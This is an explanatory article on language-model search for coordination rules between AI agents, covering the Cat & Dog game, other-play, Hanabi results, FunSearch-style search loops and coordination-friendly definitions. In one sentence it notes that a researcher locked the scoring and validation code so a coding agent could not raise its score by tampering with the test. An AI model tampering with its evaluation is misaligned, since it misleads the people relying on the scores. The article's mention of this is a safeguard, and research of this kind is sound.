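# Using language models to search for rules that help AI agents coordinate

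## What a coordination convention is and how a language model can search for one

A coordination convention is a shared way of acting, or of reading signals, that works because everyone involved follows the same one. For example, traffic keeps left in Britain and right in France. Neither side is better, but a driver who picks the wrong one for the country risks a crash. The best-known philosophical account comes from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) briefly restates it, defining a convention as a regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions and that sustains itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical treatments agree that conventions are "up to us", in the sense that neither human nature nor the outside world determines which one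 a group ends up with.

Software agents now run into the same problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026) cites coding tools such as Cursor, where agents built on different companies' language models work on the same program. It also cites a video of two Waymo driverless cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through.

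Engineers usually write the rules for such cases by hand. In 2026 several research groups instead had a language model write candidate rules, tested each one in simulation, and kept those that scored well. It is hard to say whether these rules are better than those a careful person would write, because a rule can score well in simulation and still fail with an unfamiliar partner. A very small game shows how this can happen.

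### The Cat & Dog game

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced the game Cat & Dog in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), a paper on training agents that do not pass information through arbitrary conventions. Two players, Alice and Bob, share every reward. A wall separates them. On Alice's side there is either a cat or a dog, at random, and only Alice can see which.

Alice moves first. She can bail, which ends the game with a reward of 1. She can remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal but carries a penalty of 5. Or she can turn on a light bulb on Bob's side or leave it off, with no penalty for either choice. Bob can then bail for a reward of 0.5 or name the animal, for a reward of +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

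Suppose Alice and Bob both use the code "light on means cat". When Alice sees a cat, she turns on the light and Bob says "cat". When she sees a dog, she leaves the light off and Bob says "dog". They earn 10 each time, and they would do just as well if both used "light on means dog". But if Alice uses the first code and Bob uses the second, he says "dog" when she sees a cat and "cat" when she sees a dog. They lose 10 every time, whereas guessing with a coin flip would average 0.

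| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alice turns the light on for a cat | 10 | −10 |
| Alice turns the light on for a dog | −10 | 10 |
| Alice removes the wall | 5 | 5 |
| Alice bails | 1 | 1 |

Removing the wall earns −5 + 10 = 5 whatever code Bob has in mind, because Bob can simply look.

Suppose that Bob shares Alice's code with probability *p*, and assume that he guesses. Signalling is then worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, on average, so it beats the 5 from removing the wall only if *p* is above three quarters. If Alice has never met Bob and has no reason to expect one of the two codes over the other, *p* is one half and signalling is worth 0, which is worse than even bailing. The light codes are *arbitrary conventions*, meaning that an equally good but incompatible code could replace either one. Removing the wall is a *safe fallback*, an action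 with a modest guaranteed reward that needs no convention.

Language models often miss this. In one episode that Hayler and colleagues recorded, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. The prompts explained that the score would come from play with other agents. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and considered the guaranteed 5. It still tried for the 10, because it reasoned that acting usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as a warning, called "light on = dog" the natural convention, and guessed dog.

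Stronger models are not reliably better at it. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, removes the wall as Alice, and as Bob it bails when it gets only a light signal. The far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turns on the light whichever animal it sees, so the signal carries no information. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often with more reasoning effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol removes it far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

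### Familiar partners and strangers

Because a score in Cat & Dog depends heavily on the partner, researchers have to say whom an agent played with. A policy is a complete recipe for choosing actions from what a player has seen so far. *Self-play* means evaluating an agent or policy with a copy of itself or with the partner it was built with. *Same-model cross-play* pairs policies that one language model generated in independent runs. *Cross-model cross-play* pairs agents or policies from different language models. Cross-play tests *zero-shot coordination*, the ability to coordinate with an independently developed partner without prior contact or retraining.

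How the language model plays also matters. A *text agent* is a model that researchers ask for an action at every turn, after giving it the rules, its role and what it has observed. A *code agent* reads the rules once and writes a program, which then plays the game. The program covers both roles, so it can give Alice and Bob the same light code. A text agent has no guarantee of sharing a code with its partner, even when that partner is a copy of itself. Over a hundred games of Cat & Dog, Hayler and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 when paired with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5. Same-model cross-play exists only for code agents, because only they produce a complete policy that researchers can pair with another.

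For two code agents *i* and *j*, the cross-play score averages over the two ways of handing out the roles:

*J*(*i*, *j*) = ½ [ *J*(*i* as Alice, *j* as Bob) + *J*(*j* as Alice, *i* as Bob) ]

A language model might write "light on means cat" into half its programs and the opposite into the other half. Every program would score a perfect 10 in self-play, but two programs drawn at random would use the same convention only half the time, so same-model cross-play would average 0. A developer who looked only at self-play scores would not see the problem.

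Real code agents come close to this. Hayler and colleagues found that many of them try to match signals to animals by alphabetical order. They put "cat" before "dog" and wrongly assume that "on" comes before "off", so they take a lit bulb to mean cat. Others read off and on as 0 and 1, so they take an unlit bulb to mean cat. Even if they all used alphabetical order, that would not guarantee agreement, because the order can change with the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

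In zero-shot coordination, developers may agree in advance on general principles for producing agents, but not on a code for a particular game. Without that restriction the problem would be trivial, because every laboratory could agree that "light on means cat" and score 10, though the code would not help with the next game. Other-play, a training rule that removes conventions resting on a game's symmetries, is one such principle. For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose a *coordination-friendly definition*, or CFD, a short text shared by independent developers that defines which actions or policies count as safe to use with an unknown partner.

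### The search loop

A person can write such a text. So can a search, and the loop behind the search is fairly simple.

1. The designer supplies a starting candidate, which may be trivial, and a procedure for scoring candidates.
2. A language model, the *proposer*, receives one or more earlier candidates in its prompt, often with their scores and some record of what went wrong, and writes a new candidate.
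3. A simulator puts the new candidate to work. Agents play under the rule, usually several times over, since chance enters both the games and the models' answers. The resulting score is the candidate's *fitness*. Candidates that crash go back for repair or drop out.
4. A selection step decides which candidates stay in the pool and which of them the proposer will edit next.
5. The loop returns to step 2 until the budget runs out, and the designer takes the fittest candidate.

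The proposer's weights don't change during the search, so whatever the search learns is stored in the pool of candidates and their scores. A search that only edits its current best candidate tends to get stuck on small variations of it. Most systems therefore deliberately keep some weaker but different candidates in the pool.

In Cat & Dog, the search might compare two candidate rules, "turn on the light for a cat" and "remove the wall", by testing them with *training partners*, the agents it uses to try out candidates. If those partners all read a lit bulb as a cat, the light rule scores 10 and the wall rule 5, so the search keeps the light rule. If half of them read it the other way, the light rule drops to 0 and the search keeps the wall rule, even though the game and the proposer are the same. Giving every training partner a copy of the light rule brings its score back to 10, but that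 score doesn't indicate how well the rule will work with a partner who never received a copy.

### From cap sets to prompts

The loop was used in mathematics before it was applied to coordination. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a frozen language model with an automatic evaluator. The researchers applied it to several problems, including the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three add up to zero modulo 3. They wrote the outer program, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector it can without creating such a triple. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities.

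Each FunSearch prompt contained two earlier versions of that function, sorted by score, and the header of a third for the model to complete. To preserve variety, the system kept separate populations of programs, called "islands". It periodically cleared the worse half of the islands and restarted each one from a good program on a surviving island. After about a million samples, it had found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, the largest known for that dimension at the time.

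A model that produces a lot of nonsense can still make discoveries this way if the evaluator rejects the nonsense. For cap sets, the evaluator can check exactly whether any three of the vectors add up to zero. Coordination has no such exact check. Its evaluator runs a simulation with particular partners, so a high score mainly shows that a convention works well with those partners.

FunSearch's successor, described in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), evolves entire codebases rather than single functions. It uses a fast Gemini model to try many ideas and a stronger model to explore ideas in more depth. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve still pairs a generator that mutates the better programs with an evaluator that the user typically has to provide. Google DeepMind used it to find a way of multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications,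 and a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A year later, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), it was a regular tool in the design of the company's AI chips.

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, but several open versions have appeared. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira et al., 2025), evolves the proposer's prompts alongside the programs and scores each prompt by the best program generated from it.

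GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) applies the same idea to prompts alone. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe that a bare score leaves out most of the information in a trial run. Their optimiser runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks and records the full trace, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and any error messages. A language model then reads the trace, describes what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, it joins the pool of candidate prompts and is tested on a larger set of validation tasks.

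To choose which prompt to edit next, GEPA also records which prompts did best on each validation task. It drops any prompt that another beats on every task, then picks at random from the rest, with each prompt's chance proportional to the number of tasks it leads on. A prompt with a mediocre average can survive because it handles one awkward task better than any other prompt. Across six tasks, Agrawal and colleagues report an average gain of 6% over GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Needing fewer runs is useful for coordination, where one trial can mean many games with several model calls in each, and Hayler and colleagues based their search loosely on GEPA.

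### Putting successful play into words

*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project, is more closely related to conventions than FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and GEPA, which were not built around them. An agent plays for a while, and then a language model reads the episodes with the highest and lowest rewards and writes a rule for getting high rewards. The agent continues training, biased toward following that rule, and the cycle repeats.

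For agents that learn by Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, the nudge is one extra term. When the learner works out which action it would take next, it picks the action *a* with the largest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + λ log π(*a* | *s*)

where *Q* is the learner's own estimate of how good the action is in situation *s*, π is the probability that the language model gives the action after reading the rule, and λ sets the strength of the nudge. The rule need not describe the whole policy. In a maze task, the language model failed every time when it had to navigate by the rules alone, yet the same rules helped a Q-learner that moved on to a new maze with the same colour cues.

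Their signalling game, SaySelect, is similar to Cat & Dog but larger. A speaker sees which two of five balls are blue and has to guide a listener to them using only numbers. Any of the 120 one-to-one codes between numbers and balls works, but people prefer the obvious one, where "1" means ball 1. Ordinary Q-learners solved the game but did not settle on the code people prefer. Learners with the language rule settled on that code without being told to.

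To test whether the rules reflected evidence from play or just repeated the only code the language model could produce, Srivastava and colleagues fixed the speaker to a scrambled code. The listener with self-generated rules adapted faster than a listener instructed always to choose its partner's number, so the rules did reflect evidence from play. But listeners trained on corrupted rules, which hindered learning, still ended up closer to the human code than listeners with no rule. Some of the human-likeness therefore seems to come from the language model's own tendencies. This is useful when the partner is a person, but less so when the partner is another language model with different tendencies, as when Gemini and GPT-5.2 gave a light bulb two different "natural" meanings.

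Rules in words have the further advantage that people can use them. In the maze experiment, 50 university students had to get through a maze they could only partly see. Some received a rule the system had learned in a similar maze, some a picture of the best route through that similar maze, and some nothing. The students with the rule needed the fewest steps.

Srivastava and colleagues kept no pool of competing rules, however. Each new rule took the place of the last.

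### What the search edits and what people fix

The 2026 searches do make candidates compete, but they differ in what a candidate is. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026), a candidate is a plain-English rulebook for a small simulated society, evolved using OpenEvolve, another open counterpart to AlphaEvolve. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026), it is Python code that decides which members of a group receive which pieces of information. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), it is most of the system around another language model that writes policies. A coding agent rewrites that system's prompts, feedback, helper functions and iteration settings.

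| Project | What the search edits | Proposer | Who plays during the search | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | English rules with priorities | GPT-OSS-120B | Six text agents, all GPT-OSS-120B | 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict |
| Colas and colleagues | A Python program for sharing | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Ten programmed agents that imitate human choices | Different elements the group discovers in 150 steps |
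| Gallego | A policy-writing pipeline | Claude Opus 4.6 | Four or ten agents running one program, by Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total reward per step, or the reward of the worst-off agent |
| Hayler and colleagues | A short definition of safe play | GPT-5.4 | Programs by Grok 4.1 Fast | Same-model cross-play in two games |

The search can change only the second column. People chose everything else, and some of those choices matter a lot. Kumar and colleagues' formula gives productivity two and a half times the weight of conflict. They acknowledge that any such formula rests on value judgments, and searching cannot correct a bad one. Gallego locked the simulator, the scoring and the validation code to keep the coding agent from raising its score by tampering with the test.

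Cat & Dog is a reason to be suspicious of the choice of partners in particular. In each of the four projects, the agents that tested a candidate during any one search came from a single source: one language model, one shared program, or one programmed model of human behaviour. Using a single source makes the searches use fewer resources and the scores vary less. It also means that candidates were kept or rejected without being tested with agents from another developer.

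## Rules written by hand for coordinating with strangers

People wrote rules for zero-shot coordination by hand well before anyone had a language model search for them. The usual formulation of the problem comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), in which Hu, Lerer and colleagues asked which learning rule independent designers should agree on before anyone has specified the games.

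A game with ten levers shows why plain self-play works poorly for coordinating with strangers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play training settles on one of the nine higher-scoring levers, but a separately trained agent can't tell which. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random will match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so both should pull it.

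### Other-play

Other-play turns this reasoning into a training rule. It relies on the *symmetries* of a game, which are ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions without changing its workings or rewards. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping a 1-point lever with the 0.9 lever isn't, because the reward changes.

Self-play looks for the policies π¹ and π² of the two players that give the highest expected score *J*(π¹, π²). Other-play looks instead for

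π\* = arg max over π of 𝔼<sub>φ∼Φ</sub> [ *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where Φ is the set of symmetries and φ is one of them, drawn at random. Each player thus trains with a partner who follows the matching policy under a random relabelling. In Cat & Dog, swapping the two animals is a symmetry, and it turns "light on means cat" into "light on means dog". The light code therefore averages 0 under other-play, and training favours removing the wall, which earns the same under any relabelling.

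Other-play is easy to add to existing software. At the start of every training game, each player receives its own random relabelling of the same game, and the rest of the self-play algorithm stays the same. Hu and colleagues also proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other designer cannot do better than to use it too. The proof assumes that states and actions have no meaningful labels, so it doesn't apply to language models, which read labels.

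### Hanabi

Most of the evidence on trained agents comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. The team scores up to 25 points by playing the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5. A player can use one of eight tokens to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. If a player plays a wrong card, the team loses one of its three lives.

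Hints are scarce, so experienced players use conventions to get more out of them. Under the "Good Touch Principle", the player who receives a hint assumes that every card it points to will be played. This makes a hint much more useful, provided both players follow the principle. Hayler and colleagues had language models play a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers, and found that the model receiving a hint often relied on the principle when the model giving it had not followed it.

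Self-play agents invent their own conventions, which can be very odd. In one pairing Hu and colleagues examined, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". To measure how common such mismatches are, the researchers trained twelve agents with each of four methods and paired them up. The base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a leading self-play algorithm at the time. Two of the methods added the task of predicting whether each of the agent's own cards is playable.

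| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

As in Cat & Dog, the self-play scores alone would hide the problem.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played once with the best other-play agent and once with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The test was small, but the gap is large, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks.

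It also shows that a high cross-play score with similar agents does not guarantee a high score with strangers. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but scored less than half of that with people.

A more basic weakness of other-play is that a person has to supply the list of symmetries. For Hanabi, the list contained only the ways of reshuffling the five colours. That doesn't rule out conventions that ignore which colour a hint names, and one agent trained with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Even a complete list may leave several equally good policies that don't work with each other.

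### Training without a list of symmetries

Off-belief learning, from the 2021 paper that introduced Cat & Dog, needs no such list. During training, each player interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a move conveys only what the game's rules guarantee.

In Cat & Dog, an Alice who moved at random would light the bulb equally often for either animal. Bob therefore still puts the odds at one half when he sees a lit bulb. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he does better to bail for 0.5. Alice can work out that signalling will bring her 0.5, bailing 1 and removing the wall 5, so she removes the wall. Designers can also repeat the procedure in levels. At the second level, players interpret past moves as those of a first-level player instead of a random one. Richer conventions can then develop, and because they build on a fixed starting point, separate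 training runs tend to arrive at the same ones. The original version reached 23.76 in two-player cross-play.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025). They used independent PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and raised its *entropy coefficient*, which sets how large a bonus the agents get during training for keeping their choices unpredictable. After training, each agent takes the action its policy rates most likely.

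With the coefficient at 0.01, two-player teams scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. At 0.05 they scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play, where the previous record was 24.30. Cross-play scores rose more in larger teams, from 3.57 to 24.28 with three players and from 0.31 to 24.10 with four.

Unpredictability helps because, as long as both players act partly at random, no code is reliable enough to be worth committing to, so training does little to favour "light on means cat" over the opposite code. Forkel and colleagues proved, for an idealised form of training, that above some threshold of randomness, training ends at the same policy wherever it starts, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike.

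The trick doesn't always work. In Cat & Dog, when removing the wall lowers the score by 3, a high enough coefficient leads Alice to remove it, for a total of 7. When removing it lowers the score by 8, the best safe total is 2, but she learns to bail for 1 instead. This happens because a coefficient high enough to stop the players from inventing codes also makes Bob so erratic that Alice can't rely on him to name an animal he is looking at. Something similar happened in Yokai, another cooperative game, where self-play and cross-play scores matched only once the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

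Still, 24.45 out of 25 is close to the ceiling, since some decks make a perfect score impossible. Any claim that automated search beats manual design must be weighed against results like this one. However, the partners came from separate runs of the same program, and for the self-play agent above, results with such partners were a poor guide to play with people. Each training run also took more than 40 hours on a data-centre GPU and produced an agent that plays only Hanabi.

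### Language models at Hanabi

Language models can play from the rules alone, without training on the game, but so far they play much worse. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier in teams of two to five, usually all copies of the same model. The best, such as o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged around 15 to 18 points, while experienced people score roughly 18 to 23.

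Even those averages make the models look slightly better than the usual scoring would, because Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points when it runs out of lives. Researchers who study zero-shot coordination normally score such a game as 0.

The experiment included hand-written help. In a setting named Watson, each model received only the current state of the game. In Sherlock, it also received general strategy advice, instructions to work out probabilities step by step, and a list of what each card could still be, computed by the game software. Models trained to reason at length mostly gained from this help, while the scores of all the others except Mistral Medium 3 fell. In Mycroft, the models had to keep such notes themselves, and the scores of the four models tested dropped by about 1.2 points (o3) to 3.7 points (o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro). So a good part of the difficulty is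 keeping track of the cards, which has little to do with conventions.

In Mycroft, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored between the two, whereas mixed teams of trained agents without a coordination rule would often have scored far lower. The result covers only one pair of models, though, and both received the same elaborate instructions and note-taking system. Hayler and colleagues object to this kind of set-up, arguing that independent developers are unlikely to share one.

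### Two questions in plain English

What independent developers might share is a coordination-friendly definition (CFD). A language model that plays straight from a description has no training run in which to use other-play, but its developer can add a paragraph to the prompt. Under the hand-written CFD of Hayler and colleagues, an action or policy is not coordination-friendly if it assumes that arbitrary conventions exist, and the text offers two questions for checking:

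- Could a different but equivalent signalling convention replace the one in use?
- Could the players swap roles, in a game where their positions are symmetric?

If either answer is yes, the agent should avoid the action. According to a note, most actions rely on some convention, so the agent has to judge whether that convention is arbitrary or essential.

This is close to a verbal version of other-play, because asking whether an equivalent convention exists amounts to looking for a relabelling that leaves the rewards unchanged. Unlike in other-play, the language model isn't given the symmetries, so it has to find them itself and decide what "essential" means.

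The text works very well in Cat & Dog. Text agents in self-play went from −0.75 to 5.00 (Grok 4.1 Fast) and from 4.50 to 5.00 (GPT-5.2). The scores of 5.00 mean that Alice removed the wall and Bob named the animal every time. For code agents in cross-model cross-play, the mean over five models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. It stayed below 5 partly because some programs apparently kept signalling. Grok's six programs averaged 6.67 in self-play with the CFD, which is the average that four programs removing the wall and two using the light would produce.

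Hayler and colleagues tested whether a few good examples would work as well as a definition. They gave text agents worked examples of ideal play in three other games and then had them play Cat & Dog. They paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in all sixteen combinations, with five games for each. The average score across all pairings was 3.3 with no help, 4.3 with the examples and exactly 5 with the CFD.

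The examples may not have helped at all, though there were too few games to be sure. Some pairs got lucky with them and averaged 7, but two copies of DeepSeek averaged −1. With the CFD, every pair scored 5 in every game. One of the worked examples came from a game with nearly the same structure as Cat & Dog, but the models often failed to apply it. Stating the principle outright, as the CFD does, seems to matter a good deal.

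### What the rule costs

Hayler and colleagues also tried the CFD in games that its wording fits less well, and here the results are mixed.

| Game | Players | Without CFD | With CFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Grok 4.1 Fast, text, self-play | 95.80 | 50.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | GPT-5.2, text, self-play | 82.71 | 50.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Code agents, cross-model | 25.49 | 36.23 |
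| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Code agents, cross-model | 9.53 | 7.10 |
| Brittle Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast, text, self-play | −149.69 | −15.86 |
| Brittle Bridge | Code agents, cross-model | −146.85 | −93.43 |

Ad-Hoc Conventions is Cat & Dog played for ten rounds, with coloured levers in place of the animals and shapes in place of the light. Repetition makes it worth risking a wrong guess in the first round to establish a code. Suppose Alice signals in that round and Bob guesses wrong. Bob learns from the penalty what her signal meant, and if she sticks to her code, they can earn 10 in each of the nine remaining rounds. They finish with 80 if his first guess is wrong and 100 if it is right, or 90 on average. Revealing the answer in every round earns only 50.

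With the CFD, both text agents earn exactly 50. The text rules out the opening signal as arbitrary because an equivalent one could replace it, so the players never reach the second round's shared code. This is *under-coordination*, meaning that agents keep to a safe fallback when they could have built a convention.

The loss looks worst when an agent is paired with a copy of itself. But code agents from different models averaged 25.49 without the CFD, about half the 50 they would have earned by always revealing. With it they averaged 36.23, still well below 50. Programs written with the CFD in the prompt often failed to cover unusual situations.

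The CFD lowered scores in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. In this game, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and chooses action A, B or C, and the second player sees the choice and responds. Action B is a safe fallback worth 8. Two opposite codes, both using A and C, are worth 10. The rewards give no reason to prefer either code, as with the light codes in Cat & Dog, but the labels make one more obvious. Nearly every code agent matched A with 1 and C with 2, and the cross-model average was 9.53 without the CFD. The CFD discouraged this shared convention, and the average fell to 7.10, which is less than the fallback is worth.

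In Brittle Bridge, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row, with a penalty of 1,000 points. One of them has to go first, and because either could, the question about swapping roles counts against any way of choosing between them. With the CFD, Grok's failure rate rose from 0.14 to 0.30 because the players often waited for each other.

Yet its average score improved from −149.69 to −15.86, because the CFD replaced a few collapses with a larger number of stalemates. Any game that ends at −20 or below counts as a failure, whether the bridge collapsed or the players dawdled. Seven collapses in 50 games would account for nearly all of the earlier average. A single collapse would lower the 50-game average by 20 points, so the later average of −15.86 means that there were none.

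Hayler and colleagues accept that the CFD causes under-coordination, but they point out that off-belief learning does too, because it treats every past signal as random and so discards any code the players form as they play. They also argue that under-coordination is better than *over-coordination*, in which agents rely on a brittle convention and fail badly.

Brittle Bridge supports them. So does Cat & Dog, where a wrong guess costs far more than the safe option gives up.

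The defence is harder to apply to Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the agents already agreed with each other and the CFD lowered their score by 2.4 points a game without making play safer. Their failure rate rose from 0.03 to 0.16.

### Do stronger models still need the rule?

If better models could recognize an arbitrary convention without help, a text like the CFD would soon be unnecessary. Hayler and colleagues tested this by varying how much a model reasons before it acts. The table shows the share of Cat & Dog games in which three newer models, playing Alice without the CFD, removed the wall.

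| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Even at high effort, Claude Opus 5 signals in about a quarter of games, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stays far below the older GPT-5.2's rate of about 75%. More reasoning lowered the smaller GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it more often led the model to imagine a convention that its partner would share. With the CFD, GPT-5 mini scored 4.47 at low effort and 4.92 at high effort. Extra reasoning seems to help more when the model has been told what to reason about.

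Models also act as if they were more predictable than they are. When GPT-5.2 was told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, as if there were one natural code that any copy would use. In the other cases it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light did not indicate which animal was there.

### Focal points

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It studies *focal points*, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for options that stand out to everyone. Two people asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 often succeed, because they pick 1, 50 or 100.

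Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A typical question lists five options, such as Friday lunchtime and Saturday night, and two players earn a reward if they choose the same one. The score is the probability that two randomly drawn players match, multiplied by the number of options, so choosing at random gives about 1.

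When asked to coordinate, people scored 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.18 on the Nottingham ones. Llama models scored 2.24 and 2.50, and Qwen models 1.92 and 2.14. These model scores come from pairing models within the same family, which makes agreement easier. In the main analysis, which covered seven models from three families, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

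A simple prompt closed the gap by telling each model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham, and that it should choose as a person from there would. On the question about times of the week, nearly all the models then chose Saturday night, as most people had. Advice to pick the option most unlike the others had little effect overall. More reasoning didn't help here either. After long deliberation, GPT-oss-120B often picked the first option on a randomly shuffled list.

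These results are compatible with the failures in Cat & Dog, because the tasks differ in three ways. Here the options have meaningful labels, a mismatch scores 0 instead of −10, and players have no safe fallback to give up. A player who must choose and loses nothing by being wrong should follow any hunch about what the partner will pick. On a question with five options, a score of 2.5 means that two players match half the time, compared with one time in five by chance. In Cat & Dog, a code that the partner shares only half the time is worth nothing.

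Labels can also create more than one reasonable focal point. Hayler and colleagues built a game in which players could meet at the lever with the highest reward, 1.01, or at one marked with a big red arrow, but failed if they chose different levers. Gemini 3 Pro reliably wrote programs that chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the arrow in all six runs. The CFD led the code agents to settle on the higher reward, although its text does not cover how to choose between competing focal points.

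The prompt about Nottingham and the CFD are both short, hand-written and effective, but they give nearly opposite advice. One tells an agent to rely on what its partner is likely to find natural, and the other tells it to distrust that. The right advice depends on how likely the partner is to agree and how bad a mismatch would be, but neither text tells the agent to weigh these two factors against each other.

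## A coordination definition found by search

The hand-written CFD was a first attempt, and it made agents too cautious in games such as Ad-Hoc Conventions. Hayler and colleagues then built a search for a better text instead of continuing to revise it by hand. They seem to have added the search later in the project, since their earlier abstract on the ICLR conference website proposes CFDs without mentioning one.

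GPT-5.4 writes the candidate definitions. Grok 4.1 Fast writes the programs that test them, with each program written in an independent run. A language model then revises the programs to comply with the candidate definition, and the revised programs play with one another. Their average score, a same-model cross-play score, is the definition's fitness.

The search uses code agents because a program, once written, can play any number of games at almost no cost. Hayler and colleagues estimate that a search with text agents would have cost about a hundred times as much and taken about a hundred times as long. The experiments in their paper cost roughly $1,000 in total in model provider fees.

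### The two training games

The search tests every definition on two games, Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge. In Brittle Bridge, two players start on the same side of a bridge and have five tiles to cross. On each turn they simultaneously choose to move forward, move back or stay, and they lose a point per turn until both are across. They may stand on the same tile, but the bridge collapses if both are on it for two turns in a row. The count restarts whenever one of them steps off.

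The quickest safe crossing takes ten turns. The leader walks straight across, and the follower steps onto the first tile as the leader reaches the last one. They share the bridge for one turn, and the follower arrives four turns after the leader.

Grok finds this plan without help. In one recorded example, it made player 0 the leader and player 1 the follower. Its programs score −9 in both self-play and same-model cross-play, so they assign the lead to the same player. When paired with programs by other models, they average −172.53.

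GPT-5.2's recorded example takes a different approach, with no fixed leader. The program begins by waiting for a random time and never steps onto the bridge while the other player is there. If both players end up on the bridge, the one nearer the start goes back. GPT-5.2's programs are slower than Grok's in self-play, at −12.84, but they average −24.48 with programs by other models, the best result of the five models tested.

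DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a program in which the leader is the player whose past moves come first alphabetically. That rule can't choose between two players who have made the same moves, and DeepSeek's programs averaged −598.45 even in self-play.

The two games reward different behaviour. In Cat & Dog, strangers do best if they avoid signalling altogether. In Brittle Bridge, somebody has to go first, and players would lose a point every turn if a definition made them both wait. Using both games therefore protects somewhat against a definition that is merely cautious. It protects less against habits peculiar to Grok, because a fixed leader scores better than GPT-5.2's more flexible approach when every partner is another Grok program.

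### The critic

A developer would normally put a CFD in the prompt of the model that writes the program, but during the search Grok writes its programs without seeing any definition. A language model acting as a *policy critic* then receives a program, the rules of the game and the candidate definition. It judges whether the program complies with the definition, explains why and returns a revised program.

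If the critic approves the program, the program stays as it is. If not, the revised version goes back to the critic, for up to four passes in all. If the critic still objects on the fourth pass, the search uses the last revision without its approval.

Every program has a half for each player, and the critic is prompted to judge each half as if the other did not exist. If the critic judged a whole Cat & Dog program, it might accept a light code that both halves share, even though the code could fail with a Bob from another program. Under a sensible definition, the critic should have Alice remove the wall and Bob bail when he sees only a light.

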